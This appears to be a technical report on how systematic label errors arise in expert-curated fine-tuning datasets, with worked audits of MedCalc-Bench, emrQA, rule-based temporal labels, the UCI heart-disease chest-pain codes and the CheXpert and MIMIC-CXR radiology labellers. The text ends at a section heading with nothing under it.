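# Systematic label errors in expert-curated fine-tuning datasets: how they arise, what models learn from them and how to audit for them

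## Labels, fine-tuning and the kinds of label error

Fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text. A fine-tuning dataset pairs each input with the desired answer, called a label. A person who misclicks mislabels one example, but many expert-curated datasets get their labels from a template, a script or another model, where a single fault can mislabel many examples in the same way. The share of wrong labels can be large. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues found that at least 27% of the test labels in MedCalc-Bench, a public test of clinical calculation, are probably wrong or impossible to compute.

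### What a label looks like

The form of a label depends on the task. In classification it is one option from a fixed list, such as the department that should handle a customer's message. In text extraction it is a stretch of the input or a value copied from it, such as the creatinine reading and its unit in a patient note. In calculation tasks it is the numeric result, and the dataset also needs a rule for how far an answer may differ from it. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) accepts an answer within 5% of the stored number for laboratory, physical and dosage equations, but requires an exact match for dates and for scores that add up points.

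A preference pair contains two candidate answers to one prompt, and the label records which one an annotator preferred. The longest labels are written replies, where the whole response is the label, sometimes including pages of reasoning before the final answer. A written reply can be wrong in only one part. For example, a sound derivation may end in a miscopied number, or the final number may be correct even though one of the steps leading to it is false.

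A reference label is the label, in whatever form, that people treat as correct when they train or score a model, though it can still be wrong. Ye and colleagues treat each reference label in their data as an estimate of the answer that a conscientious physician would give, which is a good way to think about reference labels in general.

### How training uses labels

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides training after pretraining into three methods: supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Preference fine-tuning uses preference pairs, often to train a second model that predicts which answer people would choose. The other two methods use labels in quite different ways.

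In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to reproduce the label. Training software gives it the input and the beginning of the label, reads off the probability that the model assigns to the next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjusts the model's parameters so that this probability rises. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as

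$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)\right]$$

where x is the input, y the label, and π the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to each token of the label after the tokens before it. The loss is high on a label that looks improbable to the model and low on one that the model would have written anyway. No term in the formula measures whether y is true, so training pushes the model towards a wrong label by the same rule as towards a right one. Auditors have a second use for this quantity. The loss that a model assigns to an example outside its own training data is the out-of-sample loss, and a label with a very high one deserves a closer look.

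In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model samples several answers to each question. A verifier, usually a short program, compares each answer with a stored one or runs a test on it, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. An update to the model's parameters then makes the rewarded answers more likely (*ReSyn*, 2026). *Tulu 3* (2024) named the method and replaced the learned model of human preferences with a verifier. The label, which is the stored answer, is never shown to the model and affects training only through the verifier's comparison. If the label is wrong, the verifier gives correct answers 0 and rewards only answers that match the error.

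### Scattered and systematic errors

Researchers classify label errors by what the probability of an error depends on. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) gives the standard definitions. In symmetric noise, every label has the same probability δ of being wrong, and that probability is split evenly among the other K − 1 classes, giving each δ/(K − 1). Symmetric noise is the clearest case of scattered error, meaning wrong labels that follow no pattern a model could learn from the input. A tired annotator's misclicks come close to it.

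Class-dependent noise varies with the true class. For example, a tiger is more likely to be mislabelled as a cheetah than as a CD player. A table T describes this noise completely, with the entry T_ij giving the probability that an example of class i carries the label j. Input-dependent noise, which most papers call instance-dependent, also varies with the particular example. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to be mislabelled than a clear one. According to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), most algorithms up to that time dealt with noise that does not depend on the input, because input-dependent noise is hard to model. Reassuring results from that older literature may therefore not hold for input-dependent noise.

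A systematic error is a wrong label that arises in the same way wherever some condition holds, so the wrong labels are consistent with one another. This is narrower than input-dependent noise. Blur, for example, makes mistakes more likely, but two radiologists reading two blurry films may well err in opposite directions. With a systematic error, the input also determines the wrong label. Formally, there is a condition c and a rule g such that, whenever c(x) holds, the label for input x is g(x) and differs from the true label.

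The condition that triggers an error can be broad or narrow. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) lists more than 20 faults in the code behind that dataset's clinical formulas. An equation for kidney function used a coefficient of 0.7 for men instead of 0.9, so the error applied to every male patient. A score for gastrointestinal bleeding gave four points instead of six for a blood urea nitrogen reading of exactly 70, which very few notes would contain.

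Two datasets can have the same 10% error rate but differ in how the errors are distributed. For example, each might have 1,000 examples, covering ten kinds of question with 100 examples each, and a separate template that generates the answers for each kind. In the first dataset, the errors are independent and spread evenly, so each kind has ten labels that are wrong in different ways. In the second, one template produced all 100 errors, so every label for one kind is wrong and all the others are correct. A reviewer who reads twenty examples of a single kind can expect about two errors in the first dataset, but will find either none or twenty in the second. If she picks the faulty kind, no other example of that kind will contradict what she sees, because all 100 labels follow the same wrong rule. A template can also fail on only some of its examples. One that serves 200 examples and fails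 only for men could give 100 wrong labels, with correct ones for women mixed in.

Some label errors are partly random and partly systematic. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) mislabelled a random share of their training rows, giving every mislabelled row of a class the same wrong label, one easily confused with the correct label.

Khan and Misri's own dataset also shows why agreement is weak evidence against a systematic error. A language model wrote each message to fit an intended answer. In a second pass, a model saw only the message and the list of options and chose one, and Khan and Misri kept the row if the two answers matched. This filter catches slips but, as they point out, cannot remove an error that both passes share. In this report, an audit therefore means a planned check of labels against evidence independent of the process that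 made them.

### Wrong labels, unanswerable questions and honest disagreement

The best-known count of label errors comes from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), which examined the test sets of ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. Software flagged labels that were improbable according to models that had not trained on them. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, or each of a random sample of them in the two largest datasets. An example counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with its label. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the datasets, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a huge collection of sketches. The average is a lower bound because nobody checked the examples that the software did not flag. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*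 (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) found higher rates in language data. Experts re-examined the cases in which a group of language models disagreed with the existing label, and found errors in 6% to 21% of the sampled examples across four datasets.

The crowd workers confirmed 2,916 label errors in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A majority agreed on a replacement label for 1,428 of them. For 597, a majority saw both the original label and the proposed one in the picture, for 293 a majority saw neither, and for 598 there was no majority for any answer. About half of the errors therefore had no single agreed correction, and calling all 2,916 noise lumps together problems that need different repairs.

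Strictly speaking, a label is wrong when a right answer exists and the dataset gives a different one. Fixing it means replacing it with the right answer.

Some questions have no answer. Ye and colleagues describe a question that asked for the sodium level, corrected for high blood sugar, of a patient whose blood sugar was actually low. Any number would be wrong, even a carefully recomputed one, so the only correct label is a statement that the input does not support an answer.

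Competent people also disagree on some questions. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites figures from two datasets of human preferences in which more than 30% of the examples contain disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases are pure annotation error. Separating error from legitimate disagreement takes extra work from the annotators. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset about whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, annotators explained their labels and later judged whether the explanations, including their own, were valid. A label counts as an error if it fails this check, and two different labels count as legitimate variation if both pass.

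When people or models dispute a label, an expert usually decides it, a process called adjudication. This works well for wrong labels and unanswerable questions. When competent experts would disagree, though, the adjudicated label records one defensible view. If an auditor later counts the other view as an error, that error reflects the choice of adjudicator.

### What "expert-curated" can mean

An expert-curated dataset is one whose labels rely on specialists at some stage of the labelling pipeline, the sequence of human and automatic steps that turned raw material into labels. The stage matters because a specialist may be involved in every example or only at the very beginning.

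The most demanding way to label a dataset is to have experts label each item. For the dataset in *Towards Characterizing Scientific Image Utility and Upgradability* (2026), doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and faculty marked errors in scientific figures from their own fields, after training on the types of error. Even these labels can be wrong, and Nahum and colleagues list fatigue, inattention and insufficient guidelines among the common causes.

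In a second arrangement, experts write templates or rules and software applies them. This produces silver labels, which come from a rule or model and are used in place of an expert's own. A specialist can produce ten thousand labels in an afternoon this way, but a single mistake in a template or rule can make many of them wrong.

Experts may also have annotated or written a source text that somebody else later reuses. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) describes how Cherian and colleagues (2024) labelled claims in medical answers by asking GPT-3.5-Turbo whether the reference answer in an existing benchmark supported each claim. No person judged the claims, regardless of how good the reference answers were.

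Sometimes the experts check only a sample. In *Language Models as Semantic Teachers* (2025), one pulmonologist reviewed 50 clinical reports that a language model had written from structured patient data. All 50 agreed with the data, though six contained some detail that the data did not support. The 100% accuracy figure therefore measures whether the reports agreed with the data, and a report that repeated a wrong diagnosis from the data would still have counted as accurate.

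Real datasets mix these arrangements. Khandekar and colleagues describe the answers in the MedCalc-Bench test set as manually reviewed. Medical professionals verified and corrected the values that GPT-4 had extracted from patient notes. For 11 of the 55 calculators, clinicians wrote the notes, and for another ten the notes came from templates. In every case, code calculated the final answer from the values. The kidney equation in that code had a wrong coefficient, so the label for a man's note would have been wrong even if a physician had confirmed every value in it.

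A reader can infer very little about any single label from the phrase "expert-curated", and published descriptions often omit the details that would help. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers in language processing. The papers stated the annotators' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks, but mentioned any training for only 18.7% and released the guidelines for only 34.1%. Rates across the field may be lower, since the search favoured papers that emphasised human annotation. Conference checklists do not help much either. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, observe that the answers are mostly limited to "yes", "no" or "N/A", which makes it hard to tell when people and language models labelled a dataset together.

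### Why a few labels carry so much weight

Pretraining datasets contain billions of documents, so a hundred wrong statements are a negligible share of them. Fine-tuning sets can be far smaller. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) traces the popularity of small sets to Zhou and colleagues (2023), who curated one by hand and got state-of-the-art performance from as few as 1,000 examples. In a set of that size, one faulty template with 100 examples accounts for a tenth of the fine-tuning data.

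Users also trust small datasets more because their makers chose the examples carefully and often attached specialists' names to them. Someone who would routinely filter web-scraped data may use such a dataset without filtering it.

Developers also often use the same labels, or labels from the same pipeline, for both training and testing. Ye and colleagues note that developers increasingly reuse benchmark labels as rewards. Bad training data would ordinarily lower the test score, but this reuse removes that safeguard. If one script produced the wrong labels in both sets, a model gains points for repeating the error and loses them for answering correctly.

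## Tracing how the labels were made

Since test scores can hide a pipeline's errors, an auditor has to find out how the labels were made, preferably before reading a sample of them. Reading labels one at a time will turn up mistakes, but the auditor has to guess whether each is isolated or repeated many times. If the auditor knows the steps that produced the labels, they can pick one, think of an input that would make it fail, and search the data for that input.

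### What to record about each step

Most of the work is reading: the dataset's paper, its code and some of the raw files. For every step between the raw material and the finished label, the auditor writes down:

- what the step does;
- what experts contributed to it, and whether they saw its output;
- what must be true of the input for the output to be right;
- which examples pass through it, and how many.

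The assumptions are the hardest to find because papers rarely state them. It helps to ask what the step would do with an input its designer probably didn't anticipate, such as a note typed on a different system, a missing age or a value in another unit. The counts show which assumptions to check first. Even if it looks safe, an assumption behind 50,000 labels is worth an hour with the raw files before one behind 50 is checked. The finished dataset is not enough for this check because it has often lost the line breaks, units or original codes that would reveal a failure.

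Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, suggest also noting what each kind of error looks like in the data, since that determines which check can find it. They used a language model to collect measurements of crystals from scientific papers. In an early run, nearly half of the false positives were correct numbers entered in the wrong place, for example under the wrong measurement condition. A check for implausible values will miss many of these, so someone has to compare the entries with the source papers.

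Borrowing annotations from an older project is also a step in making the labels. *RePOPE* (2025) re-examined a test that asks whether an object appears in a photograph and takes its answers from the annotations of an older image collection. Two people relabelled all 500 images and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong, compared with 1.7% of the "no" labels. The wrong "yes" labels were mostly cases where the original annotators had marked a similar or related object. The older project's purpose also matters. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) traces the label errors in a collection of scanned documents to category tags that non-specialists later added to material indexed for litigation.

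Choosing which column to take the labels from is also a step in making them. In the pathology dataset that *HISTAI* discusses, the correct diagnosis is in the "Conclusion" column. The "Diagnosis" column probably holds the referring clinician's guess, and only the notes on the download page explain which column to use.

### emrQA, step by step

emrQA is a large set of questions and answers about hospital notes. Pampari, Raghavan and colleagues (2018), in *emrQA*, wanted training data on what physicians ask of medical records, without having physicians answer hundreds of thousands of questions by hand. They reused the i2b2 datasets, collections of notes that experts had already annotated for earlier research competitions. If an annotation links nitroglycerin to a dose of 40 mg, software can put the drug into the template "What is the dosage of |medication|?" and find the answer in the note.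 The result was 455,837 question-answer pairs.

| Step | Expert input | What has to hold | Examples affected if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect questions | Physicians and other medical experts supplied about 6,700 | The questions reflect what physicians want to know | The whole dataset, through what it leaves out |
| Turn them into templates | Experts corrected about 2,000 drafts, which became 680 templates | A template makes sense with any drug or illness in the gap | Every question from that template |
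| Attach a formal query to each template | A physician wrote the queries, 94 of them distinct | The query asks for the same thing as the question | Every template that shares the query, about seven on average |
| Fill the gaps from existing annotations | Experts had annotated the notes for other tasks | Those annotations contain everything the question needs | Every question that draws on that set of notes |
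| Cut the answer out of the note | A physician vetted the overall process | The line around the annotated words is a complete answer | About 428,000 pairs, all those whose answer is a piece of text |

The experts worked mostly on the early steps, but the last step affects almost every label. Pampari and colleagues had a sensible reason for taking whole lines. There may be no simple yes or no to whether a patient's hypertension is under control, because it can change during treatment, and a physician wants to see the context. They found grammatical errors in fewer than 5% of 500 generated questions. In a separate sample of 105 questions, 6% had other valid answers that the dataset lacked, because the medication notes have no annotations linking different mentions of the same thing. Neither check compared the extracted answers with what a person would have selected.

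Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun (2020), in *Clinical Reading Comprehension*, made that comparison on the two largest subsets, after dropping answers of more than 20 tokens. This left 222,957 Medication questions from 80 templates, or about 2,800 per template, and 904,592 Relation questions from 139 templates. Two experts graded 50 question-answer pairs from each subset, and human annotators marked the correct answers for the same pairs. Yue and colleagues sampled pairs with different answers, so an answer shared by hundreds of questions counted only once.

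The table below compares the labels with the human answers and with the output of DocReader, the paper's best model trained on the data. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the label. F1 measures word overlap, so it gives partial credit.

| Compared with the emrQA labels | Medication | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers, exact match | 26.0 | 92.0 |
| Human answers, F1 | 74.7 | 95.4 |
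| DocReader, exact match | 25.7 | 86.9 |
| DocReader, F1 | 70.5 | 94.9 |

The errors arose because the software took whole lines as answers, and most documents behind the Medication subset break sentences across lines. A line in these notes often contains the end of one sentence and the start of another. In one example, the right answer was "Clindamycin was changed to Flagyl", but the label omitted the first four words and included a neighbouring sentence about the patient having no fever at discharge. The software also took whole lines in the Relation subset, but most of those answers were complete sentences. Because the fault affects all 80 Medication templates, it shows up when errors are sorted by the source of the notes but not when they are sorted by template. This is why the auditor records which examples pass through each step.

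The errors in the Medication labels matter more for some uses than for others. The experts graded the labels 3.92 out of 5 on average, where 4 means that the key parts are there with a little missing or a little extra. A physician searching for a dose would usually find it, but three in four labels are wrong for a model that has to return the exact text.

In this comparison, a model could score well above the human F1 only by reproducing the faulty cuts. DocReader came within about four points of the human score on Medication and within one on Relation. It probably had not learned to reproduce the cuts, since its exact-match score on Medication was no higher than the human one. A model can learn where the lines break only if its input still contains the line breaks. If preprocessing removes them, the errors are effectively random for the model, even though the pipeline produces them with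 perfect regularity.

The faulty labels also made the models look worse than they were. Yue and colleagues examined 50 of DocReader's mistakes in each subset and attributed 90% of them to the dataset. In the Medication subset, 78% were answers that contained the key information but started or ended in a different place from the label.

They then had medical experts write 50 new questions about notes from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records. DocReader's F1 fell by about 40 points, from 94.9 to 53.3. It would be easy to blame the labels, but DocReader had trained on the Relation subset for this test. A model that reproduced those labels perfectly would lose only about five points against human answers. The remaining loss grew as the questions moved away from the templates:

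| Questions about the new notes | Number | DocReader F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Old templates with new drugs or illnesses | 12 | 71.6 |
| Paraphrases of old questions | 21 | 57.3 |
| Entirely new questions | 17 | 35.4 |

Faulty labels would have hurt all three groups about equally. The groups are small, but the pattern suggests that most of the drop came from unfamiliar notes and questions. Yue and colleagues did not run the test with a model trained on Medication, where the label errors would have mattered more.

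The pipeline still partly caused the drop. Each question and its answer came from the same annotation, so 96% of the sampled Medication answers and all of the Relation answers contained the key phrase of the question. A model can do well on such data by matching words. The questions were also so repetitive that DocReader scored about as well when trained on a fifth of the Medication questions, or a twentieth of the Relation questions, as when trained on all of them. An auditor tracing a pipeline should therefore note which kinds of examples it never produces, as well as the errors it makes.

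### Rules that put events in order

In emrQA the annotations were sound and the software cut the text badly. Rules can also misread the text itself, as keyword rules sometimes do when they extract labels from chest X-ray reports. Polisetty and Godavarthi (2026), in *Clinical temporal relation extraction with long-context transformers*, trained models to tell which of two events in a patient's discharge summary came first. They generated the labels with rules:

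1. Search patterns find expressions that look like dates, including "yesterday" and counts such as days since an operation.
2. Software converts each expression into a calendar date, using reference times such as the patient's admission.
3. The software pairs expressions that lie within four sentences of each other and compares their dates.
4. The label is BEFORE, AFTER or OVERLAP (the same day), or NONE if the software could not work out one of the dates.

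This produced about 369,000 labelled pairs from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. One physician then reviewed 200 of them and judged 40 labels wrong (20%, with a 95% interval of 15.0% to 26.1%). Because only one physician reviewed the pairs, some of the 40 may be matters of opinion.

The search patterns treat anything shaped like a date as a date. Polisetty and Godavarthi looked at 120 cases in which a trained model disagreed with the label, and found laboratory values and medication ratios that the rules had marked as dates. They attributed 72 of the 120 cases mainly to possible label errors and another 42 to abbreviations, formatting or badly split sentences. These proportions apply only to the models' apparent mistakes, not to the whole dataset.

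When trained and tested on the same collection, all six models reproduced the rule-based labels with an average F1 across the four labels of between 92% and 97%. On MIMIC-III, the best model agreed with 96.7% of the test labels. If the physician's 20% error rate holds for that test set, the model repeated wrong labels on at least 16.7% of the set, or more than four fifths of the errors, even if all of its disagreements (3.3%) fell on wrong labels. At an error rate of 15%, the lower end of the interval, it would still have repeated at least 78% of the errors. No model could predict errors scattered at random, so most of these must follow from something in the text.

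Polisetty and Godavarthi explain that the NONE label means the software failed to resolve a date. Anyone who reused the labels without the definitions could easily take it to mean that the two events have no relation in time. NONE accounts for 23.6% of the MIMIC-III labels and 46.4% of the MIMIC-IV ones, and the models predicted it with an F1 of 97% or more on their own collection. This high score shows that a model can predict when the software will fail, which is of no use to a physician.

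### Codebooks, conversions and defaults

A mistake in the label definitions can do as much damage as one in the labelling code. The UCI Heart Disease data, a teaching and benchmark dataset from the 1980s, codes each patient's chest pain from 1 to 4. The documentation defines 1 as typical angina (the classic chest pain of heart disease) and 4 as no symptoms. *Typical Angina, Reversed* (Pattabhi, 2026) showed that the documentation has this order backwards.

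Among the Cleveland patients, 72.9% of those labeled asymptomatic (code 4) had coronary artery disease, against 30.4% of those labeled as having typical angina. To explain this unexpected pattern, Pattabhi refitted the statistical model from a study that the Cleveland doctors had published in 1986. The refitted model matched the published coefficient for chest pain, −1.10, only when the codes were reversed. With the codes as documented, the coefficient was +1.10. Raw records from the other three hospitals showed which of the three defining features of typical angina each patient had, and 93% to 96% of the patients coded 4 had all three. A file from March 1990 already used the wrong names, so the mistake is at least that old.

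Chest pain is an input in these data, and the outcome labels are unaffected. The wrong names have almost no effect on the accuracy of conventional models, which use the codes only to tell groups of patients apart, so nobody had reason to check the names based on accuracy. But the names did mislead people who interpreted the models. Pattabhi sampled papers likely to discuss the variable and found 32 that stated which way a type of chest pain affected risk. In 22 of them, the direction was wrong because of the documentation, and nine of those offered a medical explanation for the wrong direction. None of the 124 papers that Pattabhi could read pointed out the reversal.

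The mistake affects language models directly because they read the names. Pattabhi gave three small open models each patient's age, sex and type of chest pain and asked whether the patient had the disease. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random patient with the disease above a random one without it. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.458 with the documented names, no better than guessing, and 0.789 with the corrected ones. The other two models improved by 0.24 and 0.12. When the prompt included all 13 variables, the gains were at most 0.08. A fine-tuning set made by turning this table into sentences would have the wrong name in every patient's description.

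Conversions cause similar errors. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* reports that one MedCalc-Bench script multiplied where it should have divided. In *When Literature Data Mislead Artificial Intelligence in Materials Discovery*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) traced a database entry for the conductivity of a battery material to its source article, which gave the value in siemens per metre. The database, which was used in a machine-learning study, recorded the same number in siemens per centimetre, making the conductivity 100 times too high. Conductivities of such materials span so many orders of magnitude that an error of this size may not stand out. Wang and colleagues recommend that databases store the original quantity, its unit and the conversion beside each standardised value, so that an auditor can redo the conversion.

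A date conversion can introduce errors even into the corrected copy of a dataset. Rayyan, a test for data-cleaning software, pairs a table of publication records containing errors with a supposedly correct version. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) checked 44 of the dates on which the two tables differ against PubMed, the public index of medical papers. The year matched PubMed in 42 cases in the "dirty" table and in one case in the "correct" table. Of the 461 repairs credited to one cleaning program, 434 reproduced the date conversion in the "correct" table.

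Defaults are harder to spot because they fill in for missing information. The training data in *MedTVT-R1* (2025), a model that interprets heart tracings and other medical data, include 328 tracings with the label "age not entered, assumed to be 50 years old for purpose of ecg interpretation". The label describes a blank age field, which no one could detect from the tracing alone. Any other label on those tracings that depends on age may be wrong if the patient is much younger or older than 50.

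The most common default label in medical data is probably "no". *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* gives the example of a patient who is labelled negative because they were never tested. In *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026), recorded diagnoses missed many patients whose measurements were in the disease range when they joined the study. For kidney function and anaemia, diagnoses were added to the records only slowly. Some diagnoses may have been missing because a physician decided that a borderline value didn't need one. A model trained on the records learns "no disease" whether or not the omission was deliberate.

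### Warning signs

An auditor can look for most of these in an afternoon, before any expert has reviewed a label.

- Many labels share identical wording. Sorting the labels by frequency brings templates and default messages to the top.
- Text answers start or stop in the middle of a sentence.
- Values are impossible, or the extremes look too good. Manoj and colleagues found that 30 of 112 values their pipeline had accepted from three papers were defective, and simple checks, mainly against the symmetry rules of crystals, caught 21 of them. In a simulated dataset, errors made up 89% of the twenty largest values.
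- One value is suspiciously common, such as an age of exactly 50.
- No label means "unknown", although some inputs must lack the necessary information. The opposite also deserves a look, when a single label such as NONE collects every case that the software could not handle.
- A pattern in the data contradicts basic knowledge of the field, such as patients without symptoms being the sickest.
- A model agrees with the labels more often than an expert does.
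- The last expert worked on the data before the last automatic step, and nobody has compared the finished labels with the raw source.

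## Checking labels that rules extract from radiology reports

The labels in the large public collections of chest X-rays were produced by software from radiologists' reports. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) released 224,316 images from Stanford Hospital with a rule-based labeller that looks for 14 findings, such as pneumonia, fractures and pacemakers. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a Large Publicly Available Database of Labeled Chest Radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) applied the same labeller and an older rule-based tool, NegBio, to the reports for 377,110 images from a Boston hospital.

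These labels can be wrong because the software misread the report or because the report differs from what the image shows. Only misreadings matter for a language model that extracts findings from reports, but both kinds of error matter for a model that interprets the images.

### How the CheXpert labeller works

The labeller reads the "Impression", a short summary of the main findings, in three steps:

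1. It finds mentions. Radiologists compiled a list of phrases for each finding, and the software searches the text for them.
2. It classifies each mention. One set of rules looks for expressions of uncertainty, a second for negation and a third for further expressions of uncertainty. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive.
3. It combines the mentions. A single positive mention makes the finding positive. Failing that, a single uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and failing that, a negative mention makes it negative. A finding that the text never mentions stays blank.

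The order of the rules can change a label. In "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), the word "exclude" would trigger a negation rule, so a rule for "cannot exclude" runs first and marks the mention as uncertain. Missing rules also cause errors. *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) found that "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" was labeled positive for fracture because no negation rule matched the phrase.

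The default in the second step makes such errors systematic. Whenever a radiologist rules out a condition in words that the rules do not cover, the second step labels that mention as positive. In the third step, that one mention overrides any number of correct negative mentions in the same report.

Most models need a yes or a no, so people who use the labels have to make assumptions about the uncertain and blank ones. In the Stanford data, 2.4% of studies are positive for pneumonia and 8.3% are uncertain, so counting "uncertain" as "yes" more than quadruples the number of cases. Users usually count blanks as "no". About 88% of the Stanford reports do not mention pneumonia and only 1% rule it out, so nearly all the negative labels start as blanks.

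### When the software misreads the report

Irvin and colleagues tested the labeller on 1,000 Stanford reports that two radiologists had labelled. They measured F1, which combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of true cases that the labeller finds. The average F1 across findings was 0.95 for spotting mentions, 0.90 for negation and 0.77 for uncertainty.

The rules did worse on the Boston reports. Johnson and colleagues selected 687 of them so that every finding was well represented, and a radiologist labelled them. For atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), the F1 for uncertainty was 0.40, compared with 0.94 at Stanford. There were only 17 uncertain cases, but the scores for pneumonia and pneumothorax were also much lower.

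Running a second tool did little to expose these mistakes. The pneumonia labels from NegBio and the CheXpert labeller differed for only 0.6% of the Boston training studies. Of the 83 reports that the radiologist judged to rule out pneumonia, NegBio failed to label 22 as negative and CheXpert failed to label 24. NegBio used CheXpert's list of phrases for this dataset, so both tools missed any term that was not on it.

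A low error rate on negation can still make many positive labels wrong. Radiologists routinely write that there is no pneumothorax, for example. Of the 226 reports that mentioned it, 179 ruled it out, 8 were uncertain and 39 said the patient had one. CheXpert missed 16 of the 179 negations, or 9%. Its published scores imply that at most three of the 16 became "uncertain" and at most one became blank, so at least 12 became positive. Even if the labeller got all 39 real cases right, nearly a quarter of its positive labels for pneumothorax were wrong.

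### When the report differs from the image

Even a perfect reader of reports would produce many labels that do not match the images. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compared two sets of labels for 500 Stanford studies. One radiologist labelled the Impression section of each report without seeing the images. Five others labelled the images without seeing the reports, and their majority vote decided each label. Across the eight most common findings, the report labels had an average F1 of only 0.47 to 0.56 against the image labels, depending on how one counts uncertain reports.

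Another radiologist went through the disagreements with the image, the full report and both sets of labels to hand. Jain and colleagues give four reasons for them:

- The instructions differed. Report readers marked only the most specific finding, whereas image readers marked every finding that applied, including broader ones such as "lung opacity".
- The radiologist who wrote the report knew the patient's history and often had earlier images. "Decreased edema" makes sense in a series of images, but the fluid may be too faint to see in the latest one alone.
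- The report readers saw only the Impression, and some findings appear only in the longer "Findings" section.
- People make mistakes, and radiologists draw the line in different places on borderline cases.

For several findings, most of the disagreements went in one direction:

| Finding | Seen on the image, missing from the report label | In the report label, not seen on the image |
|---|---|---|
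| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened outline of the heart and the structures around it) | 223 | 5 |
| Cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) | 101 | 15 |
| Lung opacity | 100 | 50 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 11 | 65 |
| Edema (fluid in the lung) | 26 | 49 |

Jain and colleagues suggest that the 223 cases in the first row arose because the instructions had report readers leave the broader finding blank when they marked cardiomegaly. This can explain only some of the cases, since their counts imply that at most 65 of the 500 reports were positive for cardiomegaly. In many of the others, the report probably didn't mention the size of the heart. Radiologists in intensive care see a new image of the same patient every day or so, and they often don't mention an enlarged heart unless it has changed.

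Because these differences are consistent, a simple correction removes many of them. Jain and colleagues first fitted a statistical model that predicts the image labels from the radiologist's report labels. In this model, for example, lung opacity on the image is more likely when the report notes edema. They then fitted a similar model to all 14 of the CheXpert labeller's outputs, which raised the average F1 against the image labels from 0.54 to 0.65. VisualCheXbert, a language model trained to predict an image model's output from the report, reached 0.68 after a similar correction. All of these corrections need some images that radiologists have labelled directly.

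### The 2025 re-check

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, asked two radiologists whether they agreed with the labels on 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. One radiologist disagreed with 58 of the MIMIC-CXR labels and the other with 49. For CheXpert, the counts were 61 and 60.

Rafferty and Rajan chose 20 images for each of six labels, so rare and difficult findings counted as much as common ones. Their results therefore don't show that about half of all the labels are wrong. "No Finding", which the experts accepted at least three-quarters of the time, made up a sixth of the sample but 45% of the MIMIC-CXR images in the paper's other experiments. Weighting the six labels by their shares in those experiments lowers the disagreement on MIMIC-CXR from 48% to about 31% and from 41% to about 27%.

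Rafferty and Rajan also treated one of the six labels, CheXpert's "Lung Lesion", as "Lung Cancer" on a radiologist's advice. The experts rejected 17 and 14 of those 20 labels in MIMIC-CXR. A benign nodule could be a correct "Lung Lesion" and a wrong "Lung Cancer", so some of these errors probably arose in the re-check itself.

Rafferty and Rajan then compared the disputed labels with the original reports. At least one expert had disagreed with the label on 70 CheXpert images, and the report supported the expert in 64 of them, the label in five and neither in one. For MIMIC-CXR, they give 71 disputed images, but their counts of reports supporting the expert (61), the label (eight) and neither (five) add up to 74. They do not explain the difference. Whichever number is wrong, the reports supported the experts in more than 80% of the disputes. They also state that the two experts disagreed with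 each other on 24 MIMIC-CXR images and 23 CheXpert images, but their other totals imply 35 and 19.

On this evidence, most of the disputed labels were wrong because the software had misread the report. In one case, the Impression read "No definite focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia" and the label was pneumonia. Jain and colleagues found more disagreement between the report and the image, but the two studies looked for different errors. Of the 120 images in each of Rafferty and Rajan's samples, 100 were labeled with some disease, so the experts were mostly checking for false positives and had little chance to catch the enlarged hearts that reports leave out.

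The experts could be wrong too. They accepted only six and eight of the 20 pneumothorax labels in MIMIC-CXR, far fewer than expected from the 687 labelled reports. A small pneumothorax is hard to see on a frontal image, and the few reports that supported the label were mainly about pneumothorax or pneumonia.

### What a model learned from the rules

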